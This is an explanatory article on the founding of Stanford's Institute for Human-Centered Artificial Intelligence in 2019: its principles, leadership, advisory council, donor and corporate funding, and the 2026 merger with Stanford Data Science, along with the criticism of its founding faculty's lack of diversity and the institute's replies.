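# The founding of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and its early critics

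## What was Stanford HAI founded to do, and by whom?

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is a research institute that spans all seven schools of Stanford University in California. It opened on March 18, 2019, with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy as co-directors. HAI funds research on artificial intelligence (AI), teaches it to people outside computer science, and brings researchers together with governments and companies. "Human-centered AI" is the founders' name for AI that is guided by its effects on people, extends what people can do, and draws on the study of human intelligence. Within seven months of the launch, critics argued that HAI's faculty did not represent the public it spoke for, and that the institute was too close to the technology companies it meant to study.

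### From a driveway to a symposium

Li had directed the Stanford AI Lab for five years and then spent a sabbatical as chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud. Etchemendy is a mathematical logician who was Stanford's provost, its chief academic officer, until 2017.

Li and Etchemendy described the institute's origin in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), an essay dated the day before the launch. In the summer of 2016, Etchemendy was buying the house behind Li's, and they talked in her driveway. Li told him that as provost he had helped bring technology into the humanities, and that it was time to build "another arrow coming back the other direction". She said that nearly everyone building AI came from mathematics, computer science or engineering, that very few were women or from underrepresented groups, and that philosophers, historians and behavioral scientists had too little influence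 on the technology.

The founders gave the narrow background of AI's builders as a reason for creating the institute. In New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics* (2019), an interview with Anne-Marie Slaughter, Li recalled that she had long been the only woman on the AI Lab's faculty and estimated that women made up at most 10% of technical attendees at AI conferences. At the launch, she said that AI's creators need to represent humanity, a standard that critics soon applied to HAI.

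Two interested parties wrote the driveway dialogue from memory nearly three years later. Stanford HAI (2024), a fifth-anniversary article, begins instead with Li at Google, watching AI spread to Japanese cucumber farmers, insurers and energy companies. In the 2019 essay, the idea came first, and Li became more committed to it at Google when she saw how much money the industry was investing. The two versions are compatible, though the later one gives industry a larger part in the founding.

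In 2017, Li began discussing the future of AI with Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist and the university's new president. She brought in two fellow computer science professors, James Landay, who studies how people interact with computers, and Christopher Manning, who works on machine learning and linguistics. When Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year, she asked him to co-direct the institute. The group then added the bioengineer Russ Altman, the economist Susan Athey, the physicist Surya Ganguli and the political philosopher Rob Reich.

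Li made the public case in a New York Times op-ed in March 2018, while she was still at Google. The blogger Tony (2018) reprinted it in *Fei-Fei Li*. That September HAI named its first 25 research grants, and on October 18 Li and Etchemendy announced the plan for an institute in *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (Stanford HAI, 2018). They argued that the work belonged in a university because it meant exploring uncertain ground "with no promise of a commercial product". They also saw Stanford's location in Silicon Valley as an advantage, because the university could learn from the companies leading commercial AI and share insights with them.

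More than 900 people came to the launch symposium, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019). Bill Gates gave a keynote, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave the closing keynote. The industry speakers included Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research.

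Some speakers on the program discussed AI's problems and limits. Kate Crawford, a researcher at New York University and Microsoft, asked who the "we" responsible for AI was and which communities would have a voice in it. She doubted that the private sector could regulate AI as it spread. Alison Gopnik, who studies children's thinking at the University of California, Berkeley, said that machines of the time could not generalize well from a few examples, seek out the data they needed, or learn from people.

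### The mission and the three principles

HAI's formal mission in 2019 was "to advance AI research, education, policy and practice to improve the human condition". The mission rested on three principles, whose key words in the founders' essay spell HAI: human impact, augmentation and intelligence. The projects in Stanford HAI's *HAI's 2018 Seed Grant Awards* (2018) give a fair idea of what each principle meant in practice.

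Under the human impact principle, researchers study and forecast how AI affects people, and developers take the findings into account. One of the first grants went to a team of Stanford clinicians and data researchers to study what happens after hospital software gives a doctor advice. Developers had concentrated on making such advice more accurate, and hospitals learned about its side effects mostly from anecdotes and incident reports. The team proposed to search electronic health records for patterns in what clinicians did after seeing an alert, including unintended consequences.

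Augmentation means designing AI to extend what people can do rather than to replace them. HAI supported an algorithm from Stanford's Immigration Policy Lab that helps agencies decide where in a country to settle refugees. It looks for combinations of personal background and location that have led to jobs in the past. When the lab tested it on historical data, the results suggested it would improve refugees' employment outcomes by roughly 40–70% on average over existing placement practice. A Swiss pilot was not due to begin until that fall.

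The intelligence principle concerns the science. The founders thought that the AI of 2019 was too narrow to be a good collaborator, and that neuroscience, psychology and cognitive science would help improve it. HIT Consultant (2019) listed a study of "adversarial examples" in humans among the sample projects for this aim. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a machine misclassifies it. Gregory Valiant and Noah Goodman asked whether there are some settings in which a small change to almost any natural input would alter how a human classifies it.

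The wording of the principles has changed since 2018. The last column comes from Stanford HAI's *About* page as of late 2026.

| Principle | Stanford HAI, October 2018 | Stanford HAI, March 2019 | Stanford HAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human impact | Pair AI's development with "an ongoing study of its impact on human society" | Study and forecast the human impact, and guide development in light of it | AI "guided by its human impact" |
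| Augmentation | AI's purpose is "to enhance our humanity, not diminish or replace it" | Applications "should Augment human capabilities, not replace humans" | AI "designed to augment rather than replace people" |
| Intelligence | AI needs more of the "versatility, nuance, and depth of the human intellect" | Develop intelligence "as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence" | AI "inspired by human intelligence" |

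The most important change is in the middle row, between 2018 and 2019. Almost any useful product could meet a pledge to enhance "our humanity", whereas an outsider can check a pledge that applications will not replace humans. The softer wording of the intelligence principle matters less than it seems to. The event page for the launch, Stanford HAI's *2019 HAI Symposium* (2019), already had "inspired by human intelligence", so the founders were using several versions at once.

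HAI's mission has changed more than its principles. The institute now aims "to advance humanity through AI and data science", with data science reflecting a 2026 merger with Stanford's data science initiative. Landay, who now directs HAI, has also broadened the meaning of "human". On the Stanford HAI home page, he argues that AI affects people who never use it, so designers have to consider the user, the community and society at the same time. In Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI’s next era* (2026), he added that researchers should shape human-centered AI together with diverse communities, without exporting a Silicon Valley worldview. The 2019 principles already express concern for society, but they do not give communities a part in design.

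### When does help become replacement?

Li told Slaughter that she wanted the public to associate AI with the verb "augment" rather than with replacing people. Citing a McKinsey report, she said that existing technology could automate half of the tasks in various jobs, but she stressed that a task is not a job, since most jobs contain many tasks. In her op-ed she had welcomed the automation of repetitive, error-prone or dangerous work. As Li uses the term, then, a tool can augment people even if it takes over part of their work.

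Hospital monitoring is a good test of this, because Li worked on it herself and HAI was funding prototypes for intensive care. In *A computer vision system for deep learning-based detection of patient mobilization activities* (2019), Yeung, Rinaldo, Li and colleagues built software that detects when intensive-care patients get into or out of a bed or chair. Early movement helps such patients recover. The paper appeared 17 days before HAI's launch. The team mounted depth sensors, which record distances instead of ordinary pictures, in seven rooms of a Salt Lake City hospital and recorded 563 of these movements. They trained the software on two thirds of them and tested it on the rest. It correctly identified 87.2% of the frames that showed a movement and 89.2% of those that did not. It was weaker at counting the staff involved, with 68.8% accuracy.

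The software takes over watching and record-keeping, though someone still has to help the patient out of bed. Hospitals had done this work by posting a human observer or by searching health records afterwards. Yeung and colleagues listed removing the need for direct observation as an advantage of their method. They also pointed out that no observer can practically watch around the clock, so much of the information the software collects is new. The change helps nurses by giving them less to write down, but observers assigned only to watch lose that assignment. Because the system also records how many staff each movement takes, the team suggested using it to calculate the cost of care. A hospital manager could use those figures to justify either hiring nurses or cutting them.

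In a related project funded by one of HAI's first grants, Michelle Guo, Li and the physician Arnold Milstein proposed a system that spots clinicians who fail to clean their hands and reminds them immediately. The case for it is strong because, by the team's figure, infections acquired in health care kill about 90,000 patients a year in the United States. But the team wanted to "encourage and enforce" better practice, and a system that observes clinicians would most directly increase the hospital's ability to supervise them.

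Tony raised a more general objection in his comment on Li's op-ed. He quoted Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University, who had written that if technology can replace people on the job, it will, because preventing this would mean changing the basic incentives of a market economy. Li's principle addresses the people who design a tool, so it does not constrain the employer who buys it.

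A dispute at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, concerns whether software that helped nurses was later used to replace them, although HAI had no known part in it. As the nurse Marilyn Shuler recounts in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026), 12 nurses who checked whether patients' care was necessary and insured began using software from the company Datavant after a strike in early 2026. They thought it was there to clear a backlog. The hospital told them to keep using it after the backlog was gone, and laid off all 12 in July. In *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), their union, NYSNA, accused Montefiore of replacing nurses with AI. Montefiore denies this and describes the software as a nonclinical aid to paperwork. If the nurses are right, the software went from helping them in the spring to replacing them by the summer because of a staffing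 decision.

Work can also get worse without layoffs. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) draws on focus groups with nurses to create a composite character, Susan, who spends much of her shift at a screen correcting AI-written summaries of patients' charts. Her example doesn't establish how common this situation is, but it illustrates a case that the choice between "augment" and "replace" leaves out, in which a worker keeps her job but the tool changes the work she does.

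The augmentation principle can help an engineer choose between a tool that assists a nurse and one that replaces her, but it does not settle these cases. Whether losing a particular task is good for the people involved depends on whose task it was, what they do with the time, and who controls staffing. Those questions fall under the human impact principle, so both principles are needed. HAI's grants did not require both. Stanford HAI (2019) funded 29 of 143 proposals in spring 2019 and described the winners as pursuing intelligence, human impact "and/or" augmentation. A team could therefore qualify by building a tool to assist people without studying how it affected their work.

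### Four goals

Li and Etchemendy set HAI four goals at the launch. The first was research across disciplines, which had already begun. Their essay reports roughly 50 funded projects, while Adams's announcement for the university, *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reports about 55 research teams. The second was a worldwide network of like-minded institutions, to be built through partnerships and regular symposia. The third was education, both for professionals such as executives, lawyers, journalists and policymakers and for a more diverse next generation of AI researchers. The fourth was action on policy, through summits and forums that would bring together industry, government, academia and civil society.

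The 2018 announcement listed five goals, including a global dialogue on human-centered AI, which the founders called "perhaps most important". Five months later, they had dropped that goal from the list and gave first place to "real-world action", though they still proposed to work mostly through meetings.

For the summer of 2019, they promised an executive course with Stanford's business school, a first "bootcamp" to teach Congress about AI, and AI research internships for graduates of AI4ALL, a diversity program that Li had co-founded. They planned fellowships in ethics, journalism and international security for the fall. The bootcamp seems to have taken longer than planned, since Stanford HAI dates its launch to 2022.

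## How was the institute organized and paid for?

HAI began with a small leadership group, a large circle of affiliated professors, and two groups of prominent people, most of them from outside Stanford. Adams listed them all in the launch announcement, along with plans to hire faculty and share a new building. The announcement contained no budget.

### Directors, faculty and fellows

Li and Etchemendy ran the institute, and the six professors who had joined their founding group became its associate directors. A group of Stanford deans oversaw it at the launch, including Jonathan Levin of the business school, who is now the university's president. His school also helped pay for the first research grants, as Stanford HAI reported in a second-anniversary article.

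HAI launched with 200 participating faculty from Stanford's seven schools. Most of them worked for a department and gave HAI part of their time, so the figure is a poor guide to how much working time the institute had. Stanford HAI's latest annual report, for 2024–25, lists Mykel Kochenderfer, an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics, as a senior fellow. It lists Markus Pelger, who teaches management science and engineering, as a "faculty affiliate", a looser title. HAI can offer such people grants, contact with companies and a title without hiring anyone. *Stanford HAI Welcomes Six Distinguished Scholars as Senior Fellows*, a press release reposted by WindPress, welcomed Athey, who had been an associate director from the start.

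The 19 distinguished fellows were even more loosely connected to the institute. Nine worked at other universities, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Seven worked at companies, including four at Google or DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet. Two were at Stanford, and the last, John Markoff, was at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences.

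HAI also planned to hire at least 20 new faculty, including 10 junior fellows, and preferred people working between disciplines. It needed schools and departments to cooperate in the hiring.

### The advisory council

Reid Hoffman chaired an advisory council of 17. Sorted by the affiliations that Adams gave, it looked like this:

| Affiliation in March 2019 | Members |
|---|---|
| Investment firms (8) | Reid Hoffman (Greylock Partners), Jim Breyer (Breyer Capital), Steve Denning (General Atlantic), Bob King (Peninsula Capital), Heidi Roizen (DFJ/Threshold Ventures), Neil Shen (Sequoia Capital), Ram Shriram (Sherpalo Ventures), Jerry Yang (AME Cloud Ventures) |
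| Technology companies and start-ups (6) | Jeff Dean (Google), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft Research), Marissa Mayer (Lumi Labs), Eric Schmidt (Alphabet), Kevin Scott (Microsoft), Vishal Sikka (Vian Systems) |
| Other (3) | John Hennessy (Stanford), James Manyika (McKinsey & Company), Sam Palmisano (Center for Global Enterprise) |

The grouping is rough, since Hoffman also co-founded LinkedIn and could go in either of the first two groups. Either way, 14 of the 17 came from investment or technology. None came from a labor union, a consumer group or a government. Dean, Horvitz and Manyika were also distinguished fellows.

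The council soon broadened. Stanford HAI's first annual report, issued in 2020, lists ten new members. They included Mary Kay Henry, who led the service workers' union SEIU; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a California Supreme Court justice; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer; and Stephen Schwarzman, who ran the investment firm Blackstone.

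HAI describes the council's job as advice and fundraising. In 2026 Hennessy told Stanford University that the council would offer an outside perspective and help "identify and secure the resources" HAI needs. Etchemendy wrote in Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019) that no outside entity set the research agenda, and that HAI made its own decisions on employment, policy recommendations and events. According to these accounts, the council had no formal say over research or hiring, but both accounts come from insiders and neither is a charter defining the council's powers.

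### The $1 billion goal and the founding donors

The $1 billion figure seems to have come from The Washington Post, which Higher Ed Dive credited with reporting that Stanford hoped to raise more than that amount for research, academic events, computing power and recruitment. On launch day, SiliconANGLE (2019) also called it a reported target and noted that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had the same target for its new college of computing. Quartz's *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems* later stated as fact that HAI planned to raise $1 billion from donors.

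Neither the first annual report nor the latest gives a fundraising total, so they don't show whether HAI met its $1 billion goal, but they suggest that it is still far off. HAI's income was $36.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and at that rate raising $1 billion would take more than 27 years. Its endowment, the invested gifts from which it draws money each year, paid out $4.6 million. If the payout rate was about 5%, which is typical for universities, the endowment was worth roughly $90 million. These figures could exclude pledges and gifts that Stanford records elsewhere, such as money for buildings.

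Tessier-Lavigne, then Stanford's president, thanked the founding donors at the launch without naming them, but some of their names appear on the positions they funded. Stanford University's *Stanford Institute For Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a list of endowed positions, shows that Li and Etchemendy each held a "Denning Co-Directorship". Steve Denning was on the institute's first council. According to Stanford HAI's *Steve Denning*, he is chairman of the private equity firm General Atlantic and once chaired Stanford's board of trustees.

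Hoffman and Michelle Yee fund HAI's largest grants. Stanford HAI called the couple's gift "foundational support" when it announced the first six Hoffman-Yee grants. According to Stanford HAI's *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants*, a winning team now receives up to $500,000 in its first year and can compete for up to $2 million more over the next two. Neither source gives a total for the gift. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist and HAI senior fellow, holds a professorship named after Akiko Yamazaki and Jerry Yang, a third council member. At least three of HAI's 17 original advisers therefore have their names on its posts or grants, or on a chair that one of its fellows holds.

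*Support HAI*, Stanford HAI's page for donors, currently lists the cost of endowing a professor as at least $6 million. HAI seeks another $2 million to start a new professor's research, and $30 million to fund its seed grants permanently.

### What companies pay for

HAI had corporate members by 2020, including Amazon Web Services (AWS) and IBM as founding members, the top tier. An undated Stanford HAI brochure lists the terms of this tier. A company pays $5 million a year for three years. In return, HAI creates an annual "wallet" of $1,155,000, which the company can spend on research and other activities across Stanford that match its AI priorities. For example, the company could fund a joint project with a professor, send its researchers to work on campus, or have one of its experts mentor a doctoral student under a professor's guidance. HAI does not explain in the brochure how it uses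 the other $3.8 million or so a year.

The cheaper tier dates from 2022. Stanford HAI's *HAI Corporate Affiliate Program* (2022) lists a fee of $1 million a year and a $400,000 wallet that affiliates can spend on "research tokens". Each token costs $85,000 and supports projects that fit the affiliate's "priorities and corporate agendas". Affiliates can also send two visiting scholars, learn about AI policy from HAI's policy team, and fill one seat in each executive course. AIwire (2022) reported that the consulting firm Accenture became the first affiliate in December 2022.

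These fees are high for Stanford. In *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019), The Stanford Daily found 68 such programs on campus, with annual fees from $15,000 in statistics to $500,000 for the top tier at one computing lab. The Stanford AI Lab charged $200,000.

Stanford's rules limit what an affiliate can buy. Professors choose their own topics and methods, they publish their results, and the company gets no special rights to intellectual property. A program also can't promise a member a particular report or work plan. At the AI Lab, which joined HAI in 2025, a member that gives extra money may ask for it to go to a certain professor or research area, but the program's director decides, according to the lab's *AI Affiliates Program*.

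The same rules may not cover the $5 million tier. HAI lists it separately from its affiliate program, and the brochure offers work on members' "biggest R&D challenges" with measurable outcomes. That sounds closer to contract research than the university allows in an affiliate program.

In 2024–25, the affiliate program supported work by more than 40 professors. This work included a paper by Pelger on statistical arbitrage, which is trading on temporary differences in the prices of related securities. Another paper, by Michael Bernstein, used AI agents to simulate human behavior. HAI also taught executive courses for Accenture's clients in Abu Dhabi and Singapore.

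### Income and spending

In October 2019, Etchemendy named five sources from which HAI was seeking money: federal research funding, foundations, individual philanthropy, corporate philanthropy and corporate research grants. He argued that a broad base would keep it from depending on any one of them. The two annual reports use different categories:

| | First annual report (2020) | 2025 fiscal year |
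|---|---|---|
| Gifts | $14.9 million (84%) | $30.3 million (84%), including "other income" |
| Endowment payouts | $0.8 million (5%) | $4.6 million (13%) |
| Cloud computing credits | $2.0 million (11%) | Not listed as income |
| Sponsored research | Not listed | $1.4 million (4%) |
| Total income | $17.8 million | $36.2 million |
| Total spending | $9.8 million | $34.5 million |

HAI's income doubled, and gifts still made up about five-sixths of it. The accounts do not divide those gifts among individuals, foundations and companies, so readers cannot check whether the funding base is as broad as Etchemendy intended. The accounts also do not list federal money separately. Any in the 2025 figures is probably included in sponsored research, meaning projects that an outside funder pays for under an agreement.

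Corporate membership fees have no line of their own either. They are most likely counted under "gifts and other income" and could be a large part of it. Elsewhere in the latest report, HAI states that it secured $22 million through its industry programs during the academic year. That equals 61% of its income for the fiscal year, although some of the money may be for later years. A single company paying the full $5 million fee would supply about 14% of the year's income.

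HAI's first accounts show an institute still getting started, since it took in almost $8 million more than it spent. Research programs cost $2.4 million and operations $2.2 million. HAI spent another $2.0 million on partnerships, communications and engagement, nearly eight times what it spent on its education and policy programs combined. Those programs were meant to serve two of its four founding goals, though some of the $762,000 for workshops and events may also have served those goals.

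By 2025, research spending had grown to $12.6 million, or 36% of the total, and operations spending to $10.5 million, or 31%. HAI itemizes $3.0 million of the research money as Hoffman-Yee grants, $2.3 million as seed grants and $0.4 million as cloud credits, but doesn't break down the remaining $6.9 million. Neither report shows how much any donor or company gave.

### The 2026 merger

On May 4, 2026, Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, an initiative that ran research centers, fellowships and a computing cluster called Marlowe. The combined institute kept HAI's name. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026), HAI brought a network of more than 400 scholars and $60 million in cumulative grants. Stanford University's *‘Big steps ahead’ for Stanford HAI* put the grant total at $40 million at HAI's fifth anniversary.

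Landay, who had become a third co-director, now leads the institute alone. Etchemendy remains as a senior fellow and adviser. Emmanuel Candès, the mathematician and statistician who started the data science initiative, became an associate director in charge of computing resources. Li became a special adviser on AI to President Levin and now co-chairs the advisory council with Hennessy.

HAI was first led by a computer scientist and a philosopher. Its director and both chairs of its council are now professors of computer science, even though the founders complained that too few people from other fields were shaping AI. The associate directors are more varied, and in the latest annual report they include the law professor Julian Nyarko, the political scientist Amy Zegart and Ge Wang, who teaches music. The council is supposed to supply an outside perspective. An outside investor chaired it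 in 2019, but both of its current chairs are Stanford professors.

### What became of the hires and the building

Prominent recruits in HAI's list of milestones include Brynjolfsson, who came from MIT in 2020, and Yejin Choi, a specialist in language models who arrived in 2025. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation endowed Choi's professorship. Peter Norvig joined in 2021, but as an education fellow. HAI wrote in the merger announcement that it had "hired junior and senior faculty" but gave no number, so it is unknown whether it reached 20. Cost may have been an obstacle, because endowing 20 professorships at HAI's current minimum would take $120 million.

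In 2019, HAI and a new data science institute were to anchor a 200,000-square-foot building. The university's trustees approved a building for computing and data science in December 2020. Zaidel and Ehsan, who covered the decision for The Stanford Daily, named statistics, computer science and symbolic systems among the programs it would support, but did not mention HAI. The building opened in January 2025, more than a year late, as the Computing and Data Science building, or CoDa. Stanford University's *CoDa marks new era for computing and data science at Stanford* (2025) gives its size as 167,000 square feet and lists Stanford Data Science, but not HAI, among the occupants.

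The 2019 plan probably led to the Computing and Data Science building (CoDa). Architects began work on CoDa that year, according to The Stanford Daily's *Computing and Data Science building opens its doors* (2025), and one of the two intended main occupants moved in. Stanford HAI's *Powering the Moonshot for Human-Centered AI* lists HAI's address in late 2024 as the Gates Computer Science Building. HAI gained a place in CoDa only when it absorbed the data science initiative, which already had offices there.

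## How representative was the founding faculty, and how did the institute answer its critics?

Critics judged HAI by its website's statement that "the creators and designers of AI must be broadly representative of humanity". The statement appeared in *Letter from the Denning Co-Directors*, Li and Etchemendy's welcome to visitors to the site. The cybersecurity executive Chad Loder and several news outlets mistakenly called it HAI's mission. The formal mission did not mention who should build AI.

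The mistake doesn't help HAI much. In the letter, representation is a condition for AI to serve "the collective needs of humanity", and Li made the same point at the launch. The founders also listed the kinds of diversity they had in mind: gender, ethnicity, nationality, culture, age and academic discipline. With professors from all seven of Stanford's schools, HAI could reasonably claim diversity of academic discipline, but Loder's complaint was about ethnicity.

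### The faculty page

On Thursday, March 21, three days after HAI opened, Loder wrote in a Twitter post reproduced by Packt Hub that the institute's website listed 121 faculty members and that "not a single faculty member is Black". That morning, a reporter working on Gizmodo's *Stanford’s New Institute to Ensure AI Is ‘Representative of Humanity’* wrote to Stanford. Soon afterwards, HAI added Juliana Bidadanure, an assistant professor of philosophy, to the page. The reporter found that an archived copy did not include her, and saw her biography go up while writing the article. HAI added other names later.

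The timing suggests that Gizmodo's email prompted the change, although Packt Hub attributed it to comments on Twitter. Bidadanure had spoken at the opening, so HAI had good reason to list her from the start. Neither outlet reported her race, and her addition does not show that Loder had misread the original page.

Other journalists then made their own counts. *'Bias deep inside the code'* (Levin, 2019) covered the dispute for the Guardian eight days after Loder's post.

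| Who counted | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loder | 121 listed faculty | No Black members |
| Gizmodo | 114 people on the page | 72 white men (63%) |
| Quartz | 121 faculty first announced | More than 100 appeared white, and most were men |
| The Guardian | 20 leaders | Six women (30%) |
| Stanford HAI | Everyone taking part | About 200 faculty, with no breakdown |

Most of the differences come from what each source counted. Loder looked for Black faculty, Gizmodo counted white men, and Quartz counted white people of either sex. The Guardian's figure covers only the leadership. HAI's figure of 200 includes professors who were not yet on the page. Gizmodo's total is lower than Loder's even though HAI had just added someone, possibly because Gizmodo left out some entries that Loder included.

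### How far can the counts be trusted?

The people who made these counts probably judged race from photographs and names, and only Quartz signaled this, writing that faculty "appeared" white. AI Index (2018), an annual report on the state of AI, used the same method to sort professors by gender. Its compilers warned that they might have misgendered someone and regretted that they could not include nonbinary people. Race is harder than gender to judge from a picture, especially for people of mixed or Hispanic ancestry.

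Even if Gizmodo had misjudged ten people in the same direction, white men would still have been a majority, at between 54% and 72% of its total. A count of zero is much less certain, because a single mistake would make it wrong.

Roughly 80 of the 200 participants were not on the original page. Even if none of them was white, Quartz's count would still make white people just over half of the whole group. White men, however, could have been as few as 36% of it, so the majority Gizmodo reported might not hold for all 200. Loder's observation applied only to the people HAI had chosen to show the public, so HAI could not rebut it by pointing out that the list was incomplete.

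### Compared with whom?

A Stanford spokesperson told Quartz that HAI's leadership was 30% female and that a woman had co-founded the institute. That percentage looks fairly good next to university AI faculties of the time. In September 2018, AI Index collected the names of AI professors at seven universities, including Stanford, and found that on average 80% were men. Landay told the compilers that Stanford had hired most of the women on its list within the previous two or three years.

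But HAI was recruiting from medicine, law and the humanities as well as computer science, so Stanford's whole faculty is a fairer comparison. In 2017 women held 650 of the university's 2,219 professorships, or 29.3%, according to Stanford News' *Faculty diversity in the spotlight at senate meeting*. The share of women in HAI's leadership was therefore about average for Stanford.

HAI does worse in the same comparison on race. Members of minority groups held 552 of those professorships, about 25%. At that rate, HAI's list of 121 would have included about 30, but by Quartz's count, at most 20 people on it did not appear white. Some people who look white in a photograph belong to a minority group, so the real gap may be smaller. Stanford was also an easy standard to meet. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford in the 2010s* reported that underrepresented minorities made up 8% of the university's professors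 in 2019–20, compared with 34% of its undergraduates, and that the university had only one more Black professor than in 2010.

Computer science departments had even fewer Black faculty. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) found that 0.6% of tenure-track computer science faculty were Black at the 15 universities that reported race. A random draw of 121 people from such a group would include no Black members almost half the time. Some of the universities surveyed were in China, Russia and Europe, so the figure is only a rough guide to American departments. Still, Loder's count of zero would have been unremarkable for a computer science department, though HAI's founders had set out to build something broader.

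### Four different objections

Kristian Lum, the lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Levin that the oversight made her fear that HAI's other commitments, including the one to humanity's collective needs, were "empty PR spin" and that the institute would be a vanity project. One web page is limited evidence for that, since people with sincere aims can still launch an institute carelessly. But the founders themselves had said that meeting those needs required representation, so if HAI took that requirement lightly, it is fair to ask how seriously it took the goal.

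Nicole Sanchez, a diversity consultant, was concerned about tokenism, which means including one or two people from a minority for the sake of appearances. Hurriedly adding someone to a faculty page can be criticized as tokenism even when the person plainly belongs there, as Bidadanure did. The addition increases the number of minority faculty without changing who awards the grants or chooses the next hires.

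Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist at Cornell who co-founded the group Black in AI, found it encouraging that people in the field now noticed when Black researchers were missing. At HAI, it took three days for someone to point this out. Black in AI had helped make Black researchers more visible, and attendance at its annual workshop grew 2.6-fold between 2017 and 2019, according to the AI Index. This attention had not yet changed the makeup of the profession much. Of new AI PhDs living in the United States in 2019, 2.4% were African American.

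Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on responsible AI at Accenture, told Quartz that women had done much of the early work in computing, when people thought of it as typing, but were left out of the story once money and power were involved. She feared the same was happening in AI ethics, where women of color had been raising these problems for years before Silicon Valley took up "human-centric AI".

The experience of Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, gives this some support. Noble, who spoke in Berkeley two days after HAI's launch, recalled that in 2010 she had struggled to find academics willing to sit on a dissertation committee and say that technology could discriminate, Gizmodo reported. By 2019 a university could open an institute partly around that concern. HAI gave the earlier work some recognition by including Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now research institute,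 in the launch program. But hiring a more varied faculty would not meet Chowdhury's objection unless HAI also recognized and supported the people who had started the field.

### HAI's replies

HAI answered that its published list was incomplete. In a statement to Gizmodo on March 22, it also agreed that "we're not where we should be" but said it was very proud of the faculty it had assembled and "heartened" by its progress so far. It said that diversity in AI was one of the subjects it had been created to study, and that diversity was a "top priority" in recruiting 20 new faculty and awarding research grants. HAI also cited its partnership with the diversity program AI4ALL and argued that part of the long-term solution was to bring more people into science and engineering.

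The institute told Quartz that it expected the work to be hard, because of the existing statistics and "systemic issues", and to take years, but that it wanted to start urgently. It considered success critical to the future of both HAI and AI, and said reaching more people was a basic aim of its education programs.

HAI admitted the problem within a day of Loder's post. This was a reasonable answer to Lum, since an institute interested only in publicity might have disputed the count. The plan to hire was a weaker answer, because even if HAI had added 20 people of color to the original 121, white people would still have made up more than 70% of the list. HAI has also never said how many of the 20 it hired.

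HAI's affiliated faculty already worked at Stanford, which employed 159 professors from underrepresented minorities in 2017. HAI had the quicker option of inviting more of these professors before the launch, or listing those who had already joined. A shortage of Black and Hispanic AI specialists helps explain the makeup of a computer science department, but it explains much less about an institute that was looking for historians, doctors and lawyers.

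AI4ALL would take even longer to affect HAI's faculty. It reported ten times as many alumni in 2018 as in 2015, but AI Index cautioned that participation in such programs does not necessarily mean more women or minorities in the field. Most of its students were in high school, and someone who attended at 17 in 2015 would be 28 in 2026, which is young for an assistant professor. The program could be very good for its students without having affected the faculty yet.

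These replies were all about bringing in new people, so none of them dealt with Chowdhury's complaint. They also included no target or date by which the public could judge whether HAI had succeeded.

### What has changed since 2019

HAI made some changes beyond the faculty page. In its first annual report, it published a "Commitment to Action" and promised to keep assessing its attempts to promote equity (Stanford HAI, 2021). With Stanford's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity, it supported four practitioner fellows in 2019–20 and five the following year. The fellowships were temporary and did not add to the permanent faculty.

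The appointment of Michele Elam probably mattered more. Elam, an English professor who also teaches African and African American studies, had become an associate director by 2020–21. According to Stanford HAI's *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022), she served on the committees for junior fellows, postdoctoral researchers and the Hoffman-Yee grants. This gave her a say in whom HAI hired and funded, which a token appointee would lack. She also started a course in which students looked at AI through race studies, feminism and art.

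The early faculty list continued to affect HAI's reputation. In August 2021 HAI held a workshop for its new Center for Research on Foundation Models, named for the large AI systems that developers adapt to many tasks. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her that year, spoke at the workshop. The center listed her talk as "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI", a play on the center's name.

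Mitchell told the audience that her first instinct had been to decline the invitation. She scrolled through HAI's roster and remarked on how similar its founding faculty had been to one another. She accepted that HAI had not meant to exclude anyone, but she saw the lack of intent as the problem, because people who don't examine their biases end up signaling that some people are more welcome than others. Unlike Lum's criticism, hers does not depend on whether HAI was sincere. Mitchell also said that the workshop and the center's first report had been more inclusive, and that she had come because she respected many of HAI's researchers.

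As of late 2026, HAI does not seem to have published figures on the race or gender of its faculty or hires. Its second annual report lists a total of more than 250 affiliated faculty without a breakdown. According to the report, 24 of the 54 professors who won seed grants that year were new to HAI funding, but this measures turnover rather than demographics. If HAI carried out the assessment it promised, it does not appear to have published the results.

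This is awkward for an institute that leads the AI Index and has used it to ask others for diversity data. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Diversity Report* (2021), Terah Lyons, a member of the index's steering committee, complained that it was very hard to get data from organizations on their workforces, students and faculty. "You can't be accountable to changing a problem that you don't really understand," she said. According to the article, many organizations withhold their figures because they reflect poorly on them or show little progress. Barbara Grosz, also on the committee and an HAI distinguished fellow, added that without data, universities could not tell which remedies worked.

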